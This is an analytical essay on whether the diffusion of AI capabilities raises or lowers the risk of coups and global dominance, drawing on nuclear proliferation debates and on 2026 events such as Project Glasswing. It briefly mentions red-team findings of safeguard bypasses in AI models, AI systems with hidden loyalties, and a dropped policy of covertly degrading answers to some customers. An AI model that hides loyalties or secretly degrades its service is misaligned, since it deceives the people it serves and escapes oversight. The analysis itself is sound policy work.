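Decisiveness probably varies a lot between uses of AI. In the July 2026 tests of attacks on the Chrome browser, the leading models often took full control, while Kimi K3, a few months behind, never did. That looks like a contest with a high m. Weather, luck and local knowledge make a military campaign less predictable. Fogelson and colleagues explain that where an ability has a ceiling, followers eventually become almost as strong as the leader. Even a high m then gives the leader little advantage.

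Rivals' ability to restrain a leader together depends partly on whether they can pool their strengths. Ten actors that each have last year's model still don't have this year's, but they could pool their chips to run more copies or train a better model. An alliance of states with large data centres might therefore restrain a leader, while one of states that only download models would be much less able to do so.

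Alliances are also hard to hold together. Each member would like the others to carry the burden, and may worry that an ally will gain the most. William Wohlforth and colleagues, in *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), examined eight international systems spanning more than 2,000 years and found no general tendency towards a balance of power. In ancient China, the state of Qin conquered its six main rivals between 230 and 221 BC. Together they might have stopped it, but their alliances had repeatedly collapsed.

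### What nuclear weapons suggest

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether the spread of nuclear weapons makes the world safer. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Kenneth Waltz (1981) objects to the argument most people accept, which is that each nuclear state has some chance of firing its weapons, so the total chance rises with the number of such states. He says this identifies a danger without showing how likely it is.

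Waltz thinks p falls almost to zero, because a country that attacks a nuclear state might lose whole cities, and no territory is worth that. Even a few hidden warheads are enough to deter an attack, since the attacker can't be sure of destroying them all. Waltz expects weak states to be especially careful because they have the most to fear from retaliation. He concludes that gradual spread is better than no spread or rapid spread, because states need time to learn to live with the weapons.

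Scott Sagan replies to Waltz in their book *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. Waltz assumes that states act in their own interest, but Sagan emphasises that armies and other large organisations have interests and habits of their own. Officers tend to favour attacking an enemy before it grows stronger. Governments that fear coups promote officers for loyalty, which leaves less competent people in charge of the weapons.

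Even the United States, with strong civilian control, came close to accidents. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, an operator inserted a test tape into a radar system, and American controllers thought a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa. At a base in Montana, officers altered their missiles so they could launch them without authorisation, and somebody later changed the evidence to hide this from their superiors. Sagan recommends that the United States encourage civilian control in new nuclear states, but expects this to work best in the countries that need it least.

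Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate between Sagan and Waltz an unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right only once while Waltz has to be right every time. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, nuclear states have accumulated roughly 500 years of possession. If each had a 0.6% chance of using a weapon in any year, there would still be about a 5% chance of no use over that period. With today's nine nuclear states, the same rate would mean a 5% risk of use every year (own calculations). The record makes higher rates unlikely, but it doesn't show that the annual risk is close to zero.

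The analogy between nuclear weapons and AI fails most clearly over coups. Waltz argues that nuclear weapons are useless in a domestic struggle for power because the contenders would have no sensible target; soldiers who want to rule prefer troops. AI that monitors opponents, replaces officials or controls drones is useful in such a struggle, so a government that acquires it may become more dangerous to its own people even if it behaves cautiously abroad.

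AI also becomes obsolete in a way that missiles don't. Waltz contrasts missiles with the British battleship *Dreadnought*, which made older battleships obsolete in 1906 because battleships had to fight each other. A missile only has to survive long enough to reach a city, so an opponent's better missile doesn't make it useless. An AI that defends a network against another AI is more like a battleship, because a better opponent can make it obsolete.

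AI has also spread faster than nuclear weapons. The number of nuclear states rose from seven in 1980 to nine today, which fits Waltz's condition that the spread be slow. AI abilities have spread within months, faster than most armies can revise their training.

Waltz welcomes more nuclear states but thinks the world is safest with only two great powers, because each can see clearly who threatens it. With several great powers, states misjudge their opponents and how reliable their allies are. In *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century* (2017), Stephen Cimbala argues that theories like Waltz's leave out important parts of the problem, and he worries about a world with several regional nuclear rivalries. If Waltz is right about great powers, ten roughly equal AI powers could be more dangerous than two.

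### Making destruction easy, or making defence easy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the counting argument further in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found an easy way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Hardly anyone wants to destroy a city, but among billions of people, some would do it out of hatred or delusion, or to extort money, and others would get the idea after the first attack. Hundreds of people acting separately could ruin civilisation this way, even though none of them could do it alone.

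Bostrom's hypothesis is that some level of technology makes devastation extremely likely unless the world changes in fundamental ways. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

How easy a destructive technology must be to use before it threatens civilisation depends on how much harm one success does. If five moderately skilled people needed a year to build one bulky, low-yield bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a disease that could kill billions, civilisation would probably not last more than a few years, because a single group could destroy it.

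Davidson notes that far more people want power than want to kill everyone, but the difficulty of ruling partly offsets this. Someone who releases a disease doesn't need anyone's obedience afterwards, while a coup plotter has to keep control of the army and ministries for years, and opponents with good AI can keep resisting throughout. Bostrom's argument is therefore a stronger reason to worry about AI that helps people make biological weapons than about AI that helps them govern.

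Bostrom argues that a general ability to survive such technologies would require much stronger global governance and preventive policing, possibly including constant surveillance of everyone. These measures could also create the danger that people who study power concentration fear, because whoever ran the system would already have much of what someone seeking power needs.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes a way to avoid both dangers. In his essay "My techno-optimism" (2023), he argues that people should speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, especially ones that work without a central authority. Examples include better air filtration against disease, software that resists hacking, and tools that let ordinary users check whether claims are true. Switzerland's mountains long made it hard to invade, and Buterin thinks defensive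 technology could give other communities similar protection.

In "My response to AI 2027" (2025), Buterin applies this to scenarios in which one AI takes over the world. He objects that they give the leading AI enormous new powers while leaving everyone else's defences roughly where they are now. If the leader's AI can design new weapons within a few years, AI that is slightly behind should be able to improve vaccines and secure computers too.

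In the contest model, better defence lowers m, because a strong attacker wins less reliably. Buterin's case is therefore most persuasive when the threat is conquest from outside, or an attack by hackers or a small group. It is less persuasive when the threat is a president who already commands the army. The strongest defences in most countries belong to the state, and although encrypted messages would help the opposition to organise, they wouldn't protect it from armed force.

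Strong defences can also protect a dictator. North Korea's artillery and nuclear weapons deter attempts to remove its government. Technology that favours defence would make it harder for one country to dominate the rest, but it could also make it harder for outsiders to reverse a local seizure of power.

### Control of one country

The chance of at least one successful local seizure of power isn't very informative. Forethought counts over three successful coups a year between 1950 and 2010, so the chance of at least one in any decade was already close to 100%. It matters more how many countries lose their freedom, how many people live in them and how long the loss lasts.

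AI's largest effect on concentrated power could be on how long it lasts. Suppose two countries a year become dictatorships and each dictatorship lasts 15 years on average. In the long run, about 30 countries will be dictatorships. If AI doubles the average to 30 years, the number rises to 60, even though new dictatorships are no more common (own calculation).

The spread of advanced AI will probably lower the risk in some countries and raise it in others, depending on who gets the AI inside each country. Davidson thinks fairly autocratic countries, such as China and Russia, are at very large risk of a leader removing the last limits on their power, because the leader has already removed many of the others.

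Davidson considers refusing to sell AI to such governments a delaying tactic, because he expects China to develop its own powerful AI and sell it to autocracies that want it. He also suggests selling them AI with guardrails against such uses, but this would be complicated, because a surveillance state can split its work into many narrow tasks that look harmless.

Some new autocrats would depend on a more powerful country. Davidson worries that the dictator of a small state could make a deal with a leading country such as the United States and stay in power permanently. The communist governments of Eastern Europe relied on the Soviet Union in this way. Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary in 1956 and ended Czechoslovakia's reforms in 1968. In 1989, after Moscow made clear it would no longer intervene, most of those governments fell within months.

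The number of states with capable AI is a misleading measure when some of them are client regimes. Twenty governments might run advanced systems while half of them get their chips, updates and spare parts from the same leader. In the contest model, when three rivals become clients, the leader's chance of victory rises from 17% to 42% at m = 1, and victory becomes almost certain at m = 5. Local seizures of power can therefore help one country dominate the others.

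Clients don't always stay loyal, however. Egypt expelled thousands of Soviet military advisers in 1972 and later moved to the American side. Waltz expected nuclear weapons to make weak states somewhat less dependent on stronger ones, but not independent. Open-weight models might also reduce a small state's dependence without ending it, because the state would still have to import its chips and robots.

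### Dominance over all the others

Rivals make global dominance harder only if they are strong enough to resist the leader. If small advantages are decisive, one competitor that is a month behind may restrain the leader more than a hundred states with year-old models.

A mid-tier state, though, can deter conquest without being able to win a war, and Waltz's argument works better here than it does for coups. France or Pakistan could threaten terrible retaliation against an AI leader even with old AI, as long as some of its own nuclear weapons survived a first attack. For now, that threat may protect such states better than any open-weight model.

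The protection that nuclear weapons give could fail if AI made them easy to find or disable. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which each side could track the other's missile submarines and neither could detect a launch in time. The side that attacked first would have survived almost unharmed, so each side's fear that the other would strike first could have led to war even if neither wanted one. If the leader in AI gained such an ability, a fixed number of old warheads would no longer be enough to keep other nuclear states safe, and they would have to keep up with the leader's AI.

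Diffusion might also lead a country that is ahead to act early, so that it can use its advantage before rivals catch up. The United States and the Soviet Union both considered attacking China's nuclear programme in its early years, but neither did. Waltz argues that such attacks rarely work. He says Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 only made Arab states more determined to get the bomb. Sagan's evidence about how military officers think is a reason to be less confident that leaders will always hold back.

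Davidson thinks the United States is unlikely to seize control of the world while many groups share power at home. Some of those groups value democracy and trade, or feel friendly towards allies, and American companies compete to sell AI abroad, which keeps the price down. A dictator could order those companies to charge foreigners as much as possible and hold back their best systems. A coup in the leading country would therefore remove one of the main restraints on global dominance, even if many other countries had AI.

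Some people might prefer a single leader that polices the rest. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that if only one actor had dangerous capabilities, there would be less risk of war between great powers and of catastrophic misuse. It also suggests that a completely secure ruler would have less reason to torture dissidents, though spite and fanaticism would remain as motives. But reaching that position could itself be dangerous, because rivals would take larger risks to avoid losing.

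Such policing could create a new risk. In the earlier example, twenty actors each had a 1% chance of seizing power in their own country, which gave an 18% chance that at least one would succeed. If one of them became the world's police force, it might halve the chances of the other nineteen but give somebody within the force a 10% chance of taking control of the world. The chance of at least one success would still be 18%, and more than half of it would now come from global dominance (own calculation). To justify the exchange, the police force would have to cut local risks much further or be very well protected against its own leaders.

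Outsiders can sometimes reverse a seizure of power in a single country. In 1994 the United States sent troops to Haiti to restore an elected president whom the army had overthrown three years earlier. If somebody seized power in a country that dominated all the others, no outside army would be strong enough to reverse it.

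## Who gets access before capabilities spread

The first developer to build a dangerous AI capability has to decide whom to share it with. Sharing it with everyone would give it to coup plotters at the same time as the people who would stop them. If the developer shares it with nobody, its executives, and any official who can put pressure on them, have a tool that no one else can match or even examine. Forethought worries about this kind of exclusive access, and keeping AI from others makes the problem worse.

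Followers have mostly been three to eight months behind the leaders, so a leading developer can decide only who gets a new capability first. A lot depends on how those first holders use that time.

### Using the months before others catch up

A government can monitor frontier AI by watching a few huge data centres. Stopping a particular ability from spreading, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, is much harder because the ability gets cheaper every year. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Nuclear nonproliferation had a physical bottleneck to control, and it still took decades of diplomacy and some military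 confrontation, as the Knight First Amendment Institute points out.

Toner proposes treating the lag as an *adaptation buffer*, a period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release, and forecasters by spotting the ability earlier. If forecasters see an ability coming six months before the leader has it, and followers need another six months, defenders get a year. Many of the preparations don't involve AI. Toner's examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and planning how an economy would recover from a large cyberattack. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that adaptation becomes more important as the number of developers grows and controlling them all becomes less feasible.

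Heim and Pilz, who helped describe the access effect and the performance effect, have a similar idea that they call the critical period. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, they propose that leading developers warn governments about dangerous abilities and use their better models to build defensive tools before weaker models catch up. Governments would oversee these developers closely, because new dangers appear in their models first. If an ability favoured attackers so heavily that defence was unlikely to work, Heim and Pilz would consider tighter control of compute to delay its spread. Toner also accepts short delays, but thinks that trying to block an ability forever would fail and require invasive policing.

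Toner acknowledges that adaptation might fail. Several threats could arrive at once, or a new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. Toner also says the argument doesn't apply to the frontier. An adaptation buffer can therefore help a country prepare for tools that need only a fixed level of ability, but it is little help against an actor whose power comes from staying ahead of others.

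To prepare for AI-enabled coups, countries would mostly need laws, such as rules on who may command armed drones and which records a parliament may see. Forethought wants these protections in place before AI can help much with a coup. But in a country sliding towards autocracy, the people who would write the rules are the ones the rules should restrain. Software repairs rarely face that obstacle. Hacking has become the first large test of putting protections in place early.

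### What Anthropic held back

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it didn't plan to make the model generally available. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes the model as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. It also found a flaw in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

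Anthropic also withheld the details of flaws that had not yet been fixed. For many of these it published a *hash*, a string of characters that doesn't reveal the details but will let the company prove later what it knew and when.

Members of Project Glasswing got access first. Besides Anthropic, the launch partners were the Linux Foundation and ten companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got the model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to groups that work on open-source security. In June, Anthropic began adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and health care, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). By October, security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access to newer models.

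### What defenders fixed in time

Mozilla had the clearest success. While testing Mythos Preview, it fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Anthropic's previous best model. Anthropic reported this in its May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), and said that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in total. But finding flaws had become much easier than fixing them. Maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects, and some asked the company to slow down.

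The backlog then grew. The table shows the figures for open-source software that Anthropic (2026) published on its dashboard on 2 November.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

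Maintainers had fixed about 12% of what Anthropic had reported to them (own calculation), and a patch protects only the users who install it.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a harsher assessment by the security company VulnCheck, counts only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. That is 15 more than in early September, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings in between. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports. VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was overstated. It might equally mean that defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could exploit them, which was the purpose of the project.

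Outside counts also miss much of the benefit. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that when partners such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly repair their own products, the fixes don't appear in the public ledger. Companies that own their code seem to have moved much faster than volunteers. In three weeks, business customers patched over 2,100 flaws with a Claude model already on general sale, so some of this work didn't require Mythos.

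In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3 had some of the same abilities by September, so defenders had about five months from the announcement. A well-staffed browser maker could fix hundreds of flaws in that time, but the volunteers who maintain much of the world's shared software needed far longer.

The backlog of unreported flaws also gives power to whoever holds it. By November Anthropic had a list of nearly 33,000 possible flaws that it hadn't yet reported to anyone who could fix them (own calculation). Many will turn out to be minor, already known or false alarms. Still, a thief, a disloyal employee or a government that got hold of the list would have a head start on every defender.

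### Who chose the defenders

Glasswing gave some defenders time, but also let one private company choose who could protect themselves. Anthropic looked for organisations whose failure would be catastrophic, and estimates that for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to protect the most people with limited access. But in a country the size of Uganda, the electoral commission and courts serve too few people to qualify on that measure, even though an attack on them might decide who governs.

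Small countries still benefit when partners repair widely used software. Anthropic's list of published flaws includes one in DHIS2, which health ministries in many poorer countries run. But software that a country builds for itself gets no such help. Anthropic acknowledges that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the best tools. By June it had chosen roughly 200 organisations, at most about one in a thousand of those (own calculation).

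The US government soon became involved in deciding who got access. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, officials objected to an earlier expansion plan because of security concerns and scarce compute. *Anthropic Mythos Model*, from the less established outlet TeckNexus, reports that the European Commission had to seek American permission to get access.

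On 12 June, the US government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company objects that officials gave only verbal evidence of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in law.

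Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that Washington lifted the restrictions after about three weeks and also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Selected American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, on 26 June. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that there is no set process for approving frontier models. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) describes the restrictions as a warning to foreign governments not to build their future on American AI.

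There is no sign that officials used the order against domestic opponents. But an administration that can cut off customers without a public process could do the same to a newspaper or an opposition party. Leaving the choice to the company would not remove the risk of abuse, because its executives could favour their friends.

### The July letter and its critics

The dispute over open weights became serious in July 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to matching the best American models. Reports suggested that some US officials were considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open models. On 24 July a group of companies replied with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and, a little later, OpenAI.

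The signatories argue that if many organisations can build on advanced models, competition will spread the gains and customers won't depend on one supplier. They also argue that concentrating advanced AI in a few closed models is a security risk, because it creates a few points whose failure would harm everyone. They add that defenders facing attackers with advanced AI need models of similar ability. The signatories admit that nobody can control a model's weights after release, but they oppose "premature restrictions" and ask the government to widen access to compute.

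Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered three days later that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models. He agrees that they widen access and strengthen some competition. But he doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks biology is the most likely exception. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a vaccination campaign takes years even if it goes well. He wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to pass mandatory safety tests, and would use those tests to determine how much extra risk openness brings.

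The nonprofit SaferAI has evidence that safeguards differ between open and closed models. It gave GLM-5.2, an open model, a set of hacking and biology tasks with dangerous uses, and the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports these results and quotes SaferAI's Henry Papadatos, who says defenders struggle to keep up because hospitals can't change their tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face, which hosts such models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of two closed models, though the developers can fix those safeguards.

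Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open models would favour closed ones and hand leadership in open models to other countries. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's worries about hacking credible, but thinks restricting access may favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated actors. Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and many of the signatories sell the chips and cloud services that open models run on.

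Amodei worries most that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will train the most powerful models, perhaps in secret, and use them to gain permanent military superiority. He therefore wants to keep advanced chips from China and stop large-scale distillation. Those measures would make Chinese dominance less likely, but they would also lengthen the American lead, which makes it more important that no small group can seize power in the United States.

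### A model without the machines to run it

The letter's claims about concentration hold best for the companies that develop models, because a customer who can download K3 doesn't need permission from OpenAI or Anthropic. The claims are weaker for the companies that own the hardware, because customers still need chips to run a free model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted in an earlier overview of the debate that many actors may lack the compute to use or adapt open models at scale.

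How much that matters depends on the job. For the parliament searching defence contracts in the earlier example, reading a million pages with GLM-5.3 would cost roughly $1,000, at about 700 tokens a page. Mythos Preview would cost about $17,500, at the $25 per million tokens that Glasswing members pay once their credits run out (own calculations). Almost any parliament could afford either, if it could get the contracts.

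Protecting a whole country's software costs far more. The $100 million that Anthropic set aside for Glasswing is about twice Singapore's entire language-model budget. It would pay for Mythos Preview to read 4 trillion tokens. The open model GLM-5.3 could read the same amount for $5.6 million (own calculations). An open model therefore makes defence much cheaper for a small state, but it will miss flaws that a better model would find, and people still have to check and repair the flaws it does find.

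Downloading a model does little to help an actor compete with a leader that runs tens of thousands of agents on its own research. An actor that can't afford the machines has to rent them, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which control most of the supply, all signed the letter. The letter's economic argument may well be right for an American start-up that can choose among dozens of hosts, but it has little bearing on an opposition party in a country where the government controls the local data centre, or on a state that the United States has decided to cut off.

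Konwinski comes closer to addressing this problem by proposing that public and philanthropic money pay for a research commons with frontier-scale compute, so that scientists can work at the frontier without joining a private company. He concedes that even a well-funded commons couldn't match the largest companies' budgets. The commons would give outsiders a better view of what the leading companies can do, which is useful for oversight, but it wouldn't give them equal power.

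### Comparing the ways to share access

The table compares five ways of handling a new ability during the lag. Nobody has measured their effects, so the entries are judgements based on the evidence so far.

| Policy | Effect on local seizure | Effect on global dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | Helps plotters and their opponents, especially whichever side has more machines | Keeps many actors within months of the leader, but few at its scale |
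| Sale with monitoring | Lets the seller cut off a plotter, or the opposition | Gives buyers newer AI but makes them depend on the leader |
| Early access for defenders | Protects shared software, but not against a president who commands the army | Makes other countries harder to hack, but leaves the leader ahead |
| Access for courts, legislatures and other states | Checks exclusive access, if the institutions are independent | Narrows the gap for states that also have compute |
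| Restriction | Keeps tools from plotters in many countries, but strengthens insiders in a few | Increases the leader's advantage |

The case for restricting early access to a new AI capability is strongest if the main worry is many small plots, and weakest if it is a single large one. Restricting access for a few months can be worthwhile if defenders use the time. A longer restriction gives those with access more chances to abuse their position, while the benefit to everyone else shrinks because other developers will develop the capability anyway.

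Monitored sale requires customers to trust the seller. Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy that could have worsened the model's answers to customers who seemed to be training rival systems, without telling them. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers objected. A seller could worsen answers to a court or an election monitor in the same way, and the customer might never notice.

Sharing access among institutions is the least tested option, but probably the most valuable for preventing local seizures of power. Forethought argues that exclusive access worsens the other two risk factors it identifies. Someone with far better AI than everyone else could use it to plan how to fill the army with AI systems loyal to them, or to hide secret loyalties. If several independent bodies have the same AI, they are more likely to notice. In the earlier counting model, sharing access lowers each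 power-seeker's chance of success without adding many new power-seekers.

Access to models wouldn't be enough for a legislature on its own. Forethought also wants developers to disclose what their models can do and how they use their compute, since a legislature can't ask for a model it doesn't know exists. The legislature also needs its own technical staff, rather than relying only on the executive's. Anthropic named no court, parliament or newspaper among Glasswing's launch partners. A similar programme for public institutions could give a parliament's researchers and the national auditor each new model on the same day as the president's office, under a law that the president couldn't suspend alone.

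Forethought admits that a powerful leader might remove such protections while trying to seize power. They would be harder to remove if several institutions already relied on them and the public understood why they existed.

Sharing with other states is more complicated because it usually means sharing with whoever runs them. If the United States gave its newest models to twenty allied governments, anyone in Washington would find it harder to dominate those countries, but the twenty presidents and prime ministers would also be stronger against their own courts and oppositions. A supplier could require that the courts and oppositions get equal access. A ruler who planned to seize power would probably refuse, and might turn to an open-weight model with no conditions.
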